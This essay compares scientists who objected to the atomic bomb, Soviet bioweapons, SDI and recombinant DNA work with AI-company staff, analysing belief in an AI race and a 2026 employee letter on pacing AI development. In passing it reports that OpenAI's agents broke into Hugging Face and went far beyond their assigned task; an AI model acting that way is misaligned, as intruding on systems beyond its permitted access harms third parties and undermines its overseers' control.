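
Byers (2002) observes in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* that few others at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue. Rotblat asked colleagues for their reasons before he left and again long afterwards. Most often, they said they were curious whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone. Rotblat thought all these people were a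 minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

This is one man's recollection of conversations, and someone who left might be harsh in judging those who stayed. But the physicist Richard Feynman said something similar about himself, telling the BBC shortly before he died that in the race against the clock he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

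None of the reasons Rotblat heard depended on being in a race. Fear of a German bomb had started the project, but by the time that fear faded, the work had other purposes and a momentum of its own. Groves, who directed the project, recorded a conversation of 27 March 1945 in which he and the Under Secretary of War agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead.

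Most of the scientists also knew little about the race they were in. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told the nuclear researcher Makhijani decades later that until Germany surrendered, he had thought it was the first target. Glenn Seaborg, whose team first isolated plutonium, remembered thinking the same. Yet in May 1943 the project's Military Policy Committee had favoured dropping the first bomb on a concentration of Japanese ships, partly because it thought the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. Bethe was "amazed" to hear this. Junior scientists were unlikely to have known more than he did.

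### The Franck Report

The objections that reached Washington came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had worked on producing plutonium. By 1945 it had solved its main problems, so its scientists had time to think about what would follow. The Army ordered them to meet only in twos and threes, but they organised seminars anyway. In June a committee of seven led by the Nobel laureate James Franck sent Secretary of War Henry Stimson a report on the political consequences of the bomb.

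In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) acknowledged that fear of Germany had been the main motive for building the bomb so fast. They had lived with that fear "to the last day of the European war", months after Rotblat had stopped believing in the threat. They then reasoned in the same way about the next race, with the Soviet Union, and argued for restraint.

Franck and colleagues argued that because the basic physics was common knowledge, Soviet scientists could retrace the American work within a few years, and a country that size was bound to have uranium. A larger stockpile would not make the United States safe, because an enemy could still destroy its cities in a surprise attack. Only an international agreement could make it safe, and a sudden attack on Japan would make other countries less willing to trust an American offer of one. They therefore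 proposed to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of other nations. The United States might still use it against Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and American public opinion approved.

The Franck Report also argued that even if an agreement was impossible and a race inevitable, the United States should want the race to start late, because rivals would compete much harder once they knew that a bomb worked. Franck and his colleagues guessed that after the first demonstration, other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Waiting would have kept less secret than they supposed, because Soviet spies at Los Alamos had already told Moscow about the bomb. Still, Stalin gave his own project the highest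 priority only after Hiroshima, which supports their view that using the bomb would speed up the race.

The report had little chance of changing the decision, because the Interim Committee that advised Stimson had agreed on 1 June, ten days before the report's date, to recommend using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, forwarded the report with a covering memo. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, says Compton raised doubts about the report's recommendations but urged Stimson to study them. Byers thinks the memo was meant to weaken the report's effect, and says Compton wrongly claimed that the report left out important considerations.

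Four days after the memo, a panel of four scientists that included Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, gave its own advice. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons, June 16, 1945* (1945), the panel said it could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems.

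Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, summarised Franck's arguments for him on 26 June, but it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report itself, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the report, remembered feeling that "a kind of soundproof wall" surrounded the Chicago scientists. Military censors had evidently read it closely, since they inked over parts of the text.

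### The Chicago poll and Szilard's petition

In July Compton had Farrington Daniels, a senior chemist at the laboratory, poll the rest of the staff. According to Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists We Might Not Need to Observe*, the scientists chose which of five procedures came closest to their preference for using any new weapons against Japan. Section chiefs showed the question to members of their groups, who each put the number of their choice in an envelope. Daniels (1945) counted 150 votes in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*.

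| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weapon in whatever way would bring surrender most effectively, at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
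| Demonstrate the weapon publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", is the hardest to interpret because it could mean an explosion over an empty bay or a bomb on a naval base full of people. On the first reading, 83 percent favoured some kind of demonstration short of an attack. On the second, 61 percent accepted some kind of attack at the outset. Compton wrote to Groves's staff that the favoured option matched his own preference, although he had just advised direct military use, so he at least seems to have thought the two compatible. On either reading, only 13 percent opposed all military use of the bomb in that war.

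Leo Szilard had done as much as anyone to start the race. He wrote the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged the American government to begin work on a bomb. In 1945 he wanted a public record, with names, of where scientists stood on using it. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) explained that he and his co-signers had changed their position because Germany's defeat had removed the danger they had feared, a German atomic attack that only a counterattack could deter. They asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms. Seventy people in Chicago signed this version, dated 17 July.

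Szilard also considered the objection that a protest would be useless. In a cover letter he sent to colleagues with an earlier draft of the petition (Szilard 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he pointed out that people widely condemned Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes. Those Germans would have risked their lives, whereas American scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors. The replaceability argument, that one person's refusal changes nothing because someone else will do the work, does not answer this, because Szilard was asking people to go on record whether or not they could stop the bomb.

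Secrecy kept the petition from most of the people who might have signed it. Many project workers did not know they were making a bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, copies spread quickly until the military stopped them, saying they implied that a usable weapon existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate it, saying that scientists had no business meddling in politics. Teller later said he was ashamed that he had agreed.

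The petition then went up the chain of command from Compton to Groves, who did not pass it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant filed it, and neither Stimson nor Truman read it.

Even if the petition had reached Truman promptly, it would have put little pressure on him, because the signers did not threaten to stop work. The first test had succeeded the day before, and the Chicago laboratory had largely finished its part. The scientists who could have delayed the bomb were at Los Alamos, where hardly anyone heard the argument until it was too late. Some signers may still have been punished for signing. Gene Dannen, a researcher who transcribed Szilard's petition, found later government lists that sorted them into "Important" and "Not Important" and often noted when their employment ended. He infers that officials used the lists for retaliation, which is plausible but unproven.

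### Biopreparat: a race against a programme that had ended

The rival that Rotblat feared existed when he joined, but scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme spent nearly two decades racing an American programme that had shut down before many of them started work. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. Both countries signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, but the Soviet Union developed them through Biopreparat, behind a civilian front.

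Ken Alibek joined Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, as a military doctor in 1975 and later became its deputy director. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he describes an early meeting with a KGB officer, who told him that a treaty banned biological weapons work but that the Americans had signed it too and were lying. Alibek replied that he believed this as well. He and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement that the US was ending its biological weapons programme was a trick to hide it better.

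American intelligence may have encouraged the mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that the FBI had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American biological weapons programme. If he is right, a deception meant to waste Soviet effort helped convince Soviet officials that they needed the weapons.

Alibek could not test his belief that the United States had an offensive biological weapons programme until Western governments began to learn of the Soviet one. Vladimir Pasechnik's defection in 1989 gave Britain and the United States the evidence to demand visits to Soviet laboratories, and the Soviets asked to inspect American sites in return. Alibek joined the Soviet delegation in December 1991. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, where the Army had once made biological weapons, he found that the old production buildings were derelict or had other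 uses. Nothing he saw at the four sites he visited convinced him that the United States still had an offensive programme.

By his account, his superiors nevertheless wanted a report saying that the Americans were still making such weapons. He resigned early in 1992, moved to the United States later that year and told American officials what he knew. Like Rotblat, he left after learning that the rival was not real, but it took him 16 years to find out.

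Alibek's story deserves some caution because a sincere fear of the Americans puts his career of making weapons out of anthrax and plague in a better light. Specialists have also doubted some of his technical claims. Pasechnik's evidence and President Yeltsin's admission in 1992 confirm that the programme existed, but only Alibek can say what he believed. As far as outsiders know, the colleagues who toured the same American sites with him did not resign over what they saw. Some may never have believed they were in a race, in which case the visit to Arkansas would not have given them a reason to leave.

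### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, funded research on lasers, interceptors and the computers to control them. His administration cited Soviet missile defences and laser research as a reason to hurry. The Soviet work was real, but American officials had exaggerated parts of it. When American scientists and members of Congress visited the test site at Sary Shagan in 1989, they found lasers far too weak to threaten satellites.

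David Parnas, a software engineer who had long advised the US Navy, joined a Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) panel on computing in 1985 at $1,000 a day. He resigned that June, after a few weeks, and sent the organisers a set of short papers explaining why. He argued that the software would have to recognise targets and decoys whose features nobody knew in advance, and that its first realistic test would be a nuclear war, which would be over before programmers could fix any errors. Parnas concluded that nobody could ever trust the system. He reasoned that the United States would therefore keep its missiles, while the Soviet Union would build more because it could not assume that the defence would fail.

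Parnas did not object to military work in general, which made him harder to dismiss as a pacifist. He later wrote that some colleagues on the panel privately shared his doubts but thought the money would pay for useful research. His resignation started a public argument among experts, but it also removed a critic from the panel, which reported in December 1985 that the computing problem was manageable if the designers chose a looser, less centralised system.

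In 1985, physicists at the University of Illinois and Cornell began circulating a pledge not to seek or accept SDI money, arguing that the programme was technically dubious and would escalate the arms race. By May 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half the faculty of the 20 leading American physics departments. The signers did not accept the administration's view that the country was in a race SDI would help it win, and thought the programme would itself cause such a race.

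The pledge did not leave SDI short of researchers. Its managers said they had received thousands of proposals from universities, many more than they could fund. Most of the budget went to military contractors and government laboratories, whose staff had not joined the boycott. Some signers worked on subjects that SDI would never have funded, so their refusal had no effect on them or the programme.

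The pledge probably did more damage to SDI's reputation. Supporters could no longer tell Congress that leading physicists were eager to help, and Congress repeatedly gave the programme less than Reagan asked for, though legislators were also worried about budget deficits and arms control. In 1987 an American Physical Society study group with access to classified work reported that at least another decade of research would be needed to learn whether laser and particle-beam weapons would work. That report may have mattered more than the pledge. SDI ended in 1993, after the Cold War, having spent roughly $30 billion without deploying a defence in space.

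### The recombinant DNA pause

Geneticists in the early 1970s were competing with one another for discoveries and Nobel prizes, and few were thinking about a foreign enemy. They had just learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford postponed an experiment that would have put DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium, after colleagues warned that the virus could cause tumours in rodents.

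In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, several of them leaders in the new field, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have copied DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses. The request covered the signers' own work, so nobody could accuse them of holding back rivals while they carried on.

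Scientists seem to have complied with the pause, and nobody has documented a clear violation. About 140 of them met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and replaced the pause with rules that matched precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later thought the fears were exaggerated and the pause was a mistake.

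The pause was easier to keep because it covered a few kinds of experiment for about seven months, and the researchers had plenty of other work. Anyone who broke it would also have had to publish the result to get scientific credit, which would have revealed the violation.

The geneticists did not know that, in the same months, the Soviet Union was building up Biopreparat, its biological weapons program. It did so partly because the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov had persuaded Soviet leaders that they were falling behind the West in genetics. Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar meeting, where biological weapons were not on the agenda. If the Americans had known about Biopreparat, officials might have pressed the geneticists to continue the experiments in secret.

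### What the four cases have in common

| Case | Was the rival real? | Who could check? | Was the work secret? | Did people refuse together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Germany had a project but never came close to a bomb | Intelligence officers; most scientists learned late | Yes | No; Rotblat left alone |
| Biopreparat | No; the American programme had ended | Almost nobody until the visits of 1991 | Yes | No; Pasechnik and Alibek left separately |
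| Strategic Defense Initiative | Partly; officials exaggerated Soviet progress | Outside experts could judge the physics, but not all the intelligence | Partly | Yes; about 6,500 signed |
| Recombinant DNA | Competing laboratories were real; almost nobody knew of the Soviet programme | Any biologist who read the journals | No | Yes; the whole field paused |

Who objected seems to have depended more on secrecy than on whether the rival was real, which made little difference. The Soviet scientists had no rival in biological weapons and kept developing them anyway. People refused together only where they could discuss the work openly and find out who agreed with them. In the two secret programmes, those who stopped believing in the race left one at a time and could not tell their colleagues why.

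Everyone at Los Alamos knew by May 1945 that Germany had lost, but they worked harder than ever. A person who joins because of a race and stays because of curiosity, a career or another war will not leave when the race ends. Anyone who intends to stop when the rival drops out would do well to write that down when they join and tell someone else.

Four cases cannot show that secrecy explains why some scientists refused together and others did not. The secret programmes were also the ones where objecting was most dangerous, under wartime security in one country and the KGB in another. An American professor who turned down SDI money kept his salary and his laboratory. Any of these differences might have mattered, and we cannot tell which one did from these cases. Governments also ran or paid for all four projects, and none involved employees with shares in a company that stood to win the race.

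The choice of cases also favours objectors. These cases are famous partly because someone objected and wrote about it, and we hear much less about programmes where nobody did. In three of the four, the belief in a race looks mistaken, but only with hindsight. Rotblat could not have known in 1942 that Germany would fail, and four decades later he wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation. A fairer set would include the Soviet physicists who built their country's nuclear weapons after 1945, when their rival already had the bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident, wrote in his memoirs that he had thought the work essential to keep a balance with the United States.

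## Does belief in an AI race weaken staff as a check?

Belief in an AI race can keep employees from objecting even when nobody has threatened them. Gagging clauses and the risk of dismissal discourage objections, but an engineer who expects a worse rival to take over her firm's work may not want her objection to succeed. Fear of a worse rival brought the physicist Joseph Rotblat to Los Alamos to work on the atomic bomb, and kept Ken Alibek at Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons agency, for 16 years. Leaders of AI companies now publicly state their belief in a race, and many of their staff seem to share it.

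### Why the companies stay at the frontier

Anthropic has given the longest explanation of why it builds AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to start a "race to the top" by showing that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that its competitors have to compete on safety too.

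In January 2026 Dario Amodei argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he adds that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their models. Since a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, he thinks it matters a great deal how each does it.

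In its 2018 charter, OpenAI similarly argued that it had to be at the leading edge of AI capabilities to influence AI's effect on society, because policy work and safety research alone would not be enough. It also promised to stop competing with and start helping any careful project with compatible values that came close to building human-level AI first. Google cited global competition when it dropped its weapons pledge in 2025.

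All this rests on two claims about rivals: that they would do the work anyway, and that they would do it worse.

### Glover on "someone else will do it"

The same reasoning, applied to one person's job, is called the replaceability argument. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover notes that this argument would excuse a great deal, including killing for hire, since somebody is always willing to do it. Yet he thinks anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences will find the argument very hard to refute.

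Glover does not think it helps to reply, as people often do, by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. If we describe the act fully, the question becomes what would happen if scientists took such jobs whenever someone equally qualified would otherwise take them, and the answer is still that nothing would change. If we leave out what other people will do, the question can lead to disaster. A country in a balance of terror might conclude that it ought to disarm, and be annihilated because it was the only one that did. AI companies make a similar argument against stopping alone.

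Glover finds a better answer in the side effects of refusing. The scientist could do useful research instead. If he turns the job down on principle, colleagues who respect him may think less of weapons research, and he can campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. Taking a job he disapproves of might also damage his honesty and self-respect.

The influence on other people can grow through what Glover calls a spiral, in which each person's choice affects the next person's, as when people abandon a currency because others are abandoning it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover's paper, explains that an act that seemed to make no difference then makes some. But nobody knows in advance how many refusals it takes to start a spiral.

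Side effects are not always decisive. A little-known scientist with a large family and no other job prospects may have too little influence for his refusal to matter, and Glover accepts that he might be right to take the job. Glover is also wary of people who refuse just to keep their own hands clean while others suffer for it. Unlike that scientist, a senior researcher at a frontier AI company can find other work, and colleagues listen to her, as they did to Coxon.

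Staff on large teams can also tell themselves that their own part is too small to matter. Glover answers with an example in which 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a plate of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate, so no villager can notice what any one bandit took, but together the bandits take all the food. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person who contributes is responsible for a fraction of it, even if that fraction is too small to detect.

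Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticises the simple comparison between a person and whoever takes the job instead, because the replacement gives up another post, which someone else then fills, and so on. If a safety-minded engineer turns down a job at one AI company and a rival's engineer takes it, the rival now has a vacancy, so her refusal may slow the industry slightly even if the job she refused is filled within a week.

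### When would stopping lower the risk?

The argument can be applied to a whole firm. Let r be the risk of catastrophe that the firm's work adds to the world, d the chance that a rival takes up the work if the firm stops, and r′ the risk the rival would then add. If the firm stops, world risk falls by

r − d·r′

If this is negative, stopping makes the world more dangerous. The numbers in the table are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

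| Situation | r | d | r′ | Effect of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival will very probably take over | 4% | 0.9 | 5% | Risk rises by 0.5 points |
| A rival is as likely as not to take over | 4% | 0.5 | 5% | Risk falls by 1.5 points |
| An agreement restrains rivals | 4% | 0.1 | 5% | Risk falls by 3.5 points |
| A rival will certainly take over but is no worse | 4% | 1 | 4% | No change |
| A rival will very probably take over, but the delay makes its work safer | 4% | 0.9 | 4% | Risk falls by 0.4 points |

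Stopping lowers risk whenever d, the chance of a rival taking over, is less than r/r′, the firm's risk divided by the rival's. If the firm's risk is 4 percent and the rival's is 5 percent, the firm should continue only if the chance of a rival taking over is above 80 percent. If the rival is no worse than the firm, stopping cannot raise the risk, however likely the rival is to take over. People who say their firm must continue for the sake of safety therefore need to show that a rival exists and that it is worse.

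A rival that is a year behind may eventually do everything the firm would have done, but safety researchers will have had an extra year to prepare. The table accounts for the extra year by lowering r′ from 5 to 4 percent, which is enough to make stopping worthwhile at a d of 0.9.

The estimate of 3.5 points for an agreement is probably too low because it includes only the work this firm gives up, not the work that rivals bound by the same agreement would also hold back.

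### How race belief changes what staff ask for

Belief in a race discourages employees from objecting to their own firm's work but makes joint limits more attractive to them. An employee who puts d at 0.9 will not press her firm to stop alone, even if she thinks its work is dangerous and she would face no penalty for objecting. But she has a strong reason to want an agreement, which would turn a rise of 0.5 points into a fall of 3.5, an improvement of 4 points. For a colleague who puts d at 0.5, the same agreement would be an improvement of only 2 points, because he already thinks stopping alone would help.

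Belief in a race also affects requests that stop short of a full halt. Suppose more testing would cut the firm's own risk from 4 to 3 percent, but the delay carries a 10 percent chance of letting a rival add a risk of 5 percent. The testing then lowers total risk by 0.5 percentage points. If that chance is 30 percent, the testing raises total risk by 0.5 points. A manager can therefore defeat a sensible request by persuading staff that the rival is close behind. The manager has a much weaker case against a safeguard that takes no time.

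A race gives staff more leverage but also makes them reluctant to use it. A firm a few months ahead of its rivals badly needs to keep its best researchers, but they are the people most likely to worry about what would happen if it lost its lead.

If this account is right, we should find staff asking for joint limits much more often than they ask their own firm to slow down alone.

### The 2023 pause letter

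In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter asking every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. According to the copy on Longterm Wiki, the signers thought people should develop powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable. The signers included Elon Musk and many academics, but few leaders of the companies addressed.

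No major company paused, and *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that later systems became substantially more powerful than GPT-4. The signers wanted the pause to cover all the key developers, so people who believed in an AI race could still support it in principle. But the signers could not make anyone comply, and a company that paused because of the letter would probably have paused alone.

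Amodei still thinks the letter was premature and that extra time would have taught researchers little, because the early models could not yet act as coherent agents or deceive people. He compares studying the alignment risks of those models to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

### Pacing the Frontier, July 2026

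The next large letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came from inside the companies. It appeared on 28 July 2026, shortly after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the full text, which is a few sentences long.

The signers said that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this was not guaranteed. They said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" that capabilities would advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", the signers wrote, but each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow all frontier AI development.

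They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for a way to lower d in the formula.

The letter had 1,134 signers on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The total had reached 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about the letter. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the first day's list, shows 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the first day's signers, 267 signed anonymously.

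Later that day Andrew Trask compared the growing list of signers with LinkedIn's employee counts. By his count, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The Google DeepMind figure is too high, since he seems to have divided the number of signers from all of Google by DeepMind's staff of about 10,000. thezvi found no signers from xAI and thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people.

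The signers included many executives and leading scientists. Amodei signed with four other Anthropic co-founders, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah. Other signers included OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, Google DeepMind chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon and Ilya Sutskever, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

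OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI said that AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said its own research on self-improving AI pointed to the same need.

The signers wanted the means to slow down later but took no position on whether to do it now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they called for neither a stop nor a pause. They did not specify what the tools for slowing down should be or what level of danger should trigger them, and they did not ask their own employers to do anything.

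Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, called the letter decent but too soft. He complained that a phrase such as "emerging risks" could mean today's security failures or the end of humanity. He also thought security measures and oversight would be futile once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated AI research got out of control. thezvi agreed with his version but thought many people would not have signed a letter that used the word "stop".

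Seventy of the first day's signers added comments, and several directly expressed a belief in an AI race. "We can't do this unless everyone does," wrote Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. His colleague Alex Zhao thought American companies could coordinate fairly easily and worried more about an arms race with China.

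Jon Wolverton, a Google engineer who also signed, wrote that competition seemed to keep every lab's work on catastrophic risks to a minimum, although most of the industry's leaders thought the chance of disaster was uncomfortably high. Swante Scholz, another signer at Google, worried that his own company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. His belief in a race did not stop him from saying this under his own name, but the remedy he supported was a joint one.

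The letter fits the prediction that staff will prefer joint limits. More than 1,300 people signed its request for them, and there is no comparable letter in which frontier AI staff ask their own company to slow down regardless of what its rivals do. But this is a weak test, because the organisers worded the letter so that people with very different views could sign it. Coxon, who wanted her company to stop at once, also signed.

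Signing also did not stop people from acting alone. Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, who later left Google over its Pentagon contract, both signed. Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed in October, signed too. She had written in her comment that unless companies' incentives changed, she feared a race in AI research much faster than safety allowed.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In September, Amodei went further than the letter he had signed and wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone far beyond their assigned task. He thought more capable agents with similar faults could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to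 twelve months.

He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers used the time to work on alignment. To get that time, he proposed that

- every frontier AI company give outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so they can check whether it follows its own safety practices;
- companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress; and
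- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did, which would slow it down only a little. The parts of the plan that would slow it down more depend on other companies or governments, as one would expect from someone who thinks d is high. Amodei also insisted that China must not overtake the United States and its allies. He supported limits on exports of advanced chips to China and better protection against the theft of models, which would both make it harder for a Chinese company to take up work that American companies postponed.

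Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the proposal. Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. President Trump refused to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Alberto concluded that a slowdown would not happen.

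A narrower agreement might still do some good. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field by so much that others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, d is high for either company if it stops alone, because the other is close behind, but lower if both stop together.

In a September letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), the legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI urged the companies to work together without waiting for the federal government. They thought coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The companies' lawyers may advise caution, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce can break antitrust law. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

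A single company could still show some restraint despite belief in an AI race. By late November, Anthropic had delayed training its next major model. But it did so after its main rivals had publicly endorsed a slower pace, so its managers may have thought there was less risk of falling behind.

### Is the race real, or merely convenient?

Belief in an AI race gives a company a moral reason to build the product it wants to sell, and gives employees a reason to keep jobs that may make them rich. Alberto reports that some readers took Amodei's essay for marketing before Anthropic's sale of shares. A convenient belief can still be true, so it is more useful to ask whether the company ever acts on its stated values when doing so hurts its business. Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,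 thezvi replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice, and sometimes does not.

Talk of a race can also help cause one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race was dangerous even if there was no race, because it discouraged cooperation and could push developers to cut corners on safety. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence, and that American claims of such a race might bring it about. Belief in a race can be mistaken, as it was at Biopreparat, whose scientists were racing a programme that had ended.

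How much harm such talk does depends on what each company would do if it trusted the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In that case, promises to slow down are worthless unless someone can check and enforce them. But perhaps each company would prefer to slow down if it knew the others would, and races only because it cannot be sure. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer who signed the July letter, seems to have this in mind when he writes that coordination becomes possible once people in America, China and the companies all see that the others want to slow down too.

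Anthropic's place at the frontier may affect how much risk its rivals take, which the formula treats as fixed. Amodei gives an example of the "race to the top" that depends on staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do. thezvi thinks this usually does good, although candidates may name whatever they expect Anthropic to like. His larger objection is that Anthropic also pushes others to go faster by building ever more capable models.

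Suppose, again with invented numbers, that r is 4 percent, r′ is 5 percent and d is 0.9, so stopping would raise risk by 0.5 percentage points. If Anthropic's presence also makes rivals rush, adding one point of risk, stopping would lower risk by 0.5 points. If its example instead makes rivals safer, removing one point of risk, stopping would raise risk by 1.5 points. The case for staying at the frontier can therefore depend on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either.

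People who make the race argument also rarely put a number on d, and a careful estimate would often be a wide range. If an employee can say only that d lies between 0.6 and 0.95, then with the same r and r′ the effect of stopping ranges from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 0.75. She therefore can't tell from "someone else will do it" whether her firm should stop. She could narrow the range by asking how long rivals took to match her firm's earlier models, and whether they could have done so without copying her firm.

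### Can a letter that executives sign constrain them?

Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the July letter, which may explain why the signers asked nothing of OpenAI. OpenAI's involvement also makes the letter poor evidence of what staff would demand if their managers had no say in the text. One reader of thezvi's post said that employees' letters work when they put pressure on managers, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, whereas this one tried to change government policy. The reader compared the signers to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons and ended up with little say. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that policymakers find such letters very useful because a credible public warning gives them cover to act.

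Managers who sign do put themselves on record, so an employee who wants Anthropic to accept an inconvenient limit can now quote its chief executive. But Google's staff quoted Jeff Dean's pledge on autonomous weapons, and Google signed its Pentagon contract anyway. A vaguer promise about future tools is even harder for staff to enforce.

The executives' support may also have made it safer to sign. Junior employees took little risk in agreeing with their own chief scientist, so the number of signatures is weaker evidence of courage than it would be if managers had opposed the letter.

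### Persuaded by the race, or afraid to object?

One employee may say nothing because she believes her firm must keep going or lose to its rivals. Another may want the firm to slow down but fear for her job. Better legal protection would help only the second employee, and an agreement with rivals would help only the first.

The anonymous signatures suggest that some staff may fear their employer, and fear it more when they are criticising it. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signers withheld their names from a letter that their own executives had signed. Six of the 13 signers of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, which criticised the companies, also withheld theirs. But people also stay anonymous to avoid abuse from strangers, and 13 signers are too few for a firm comparison.

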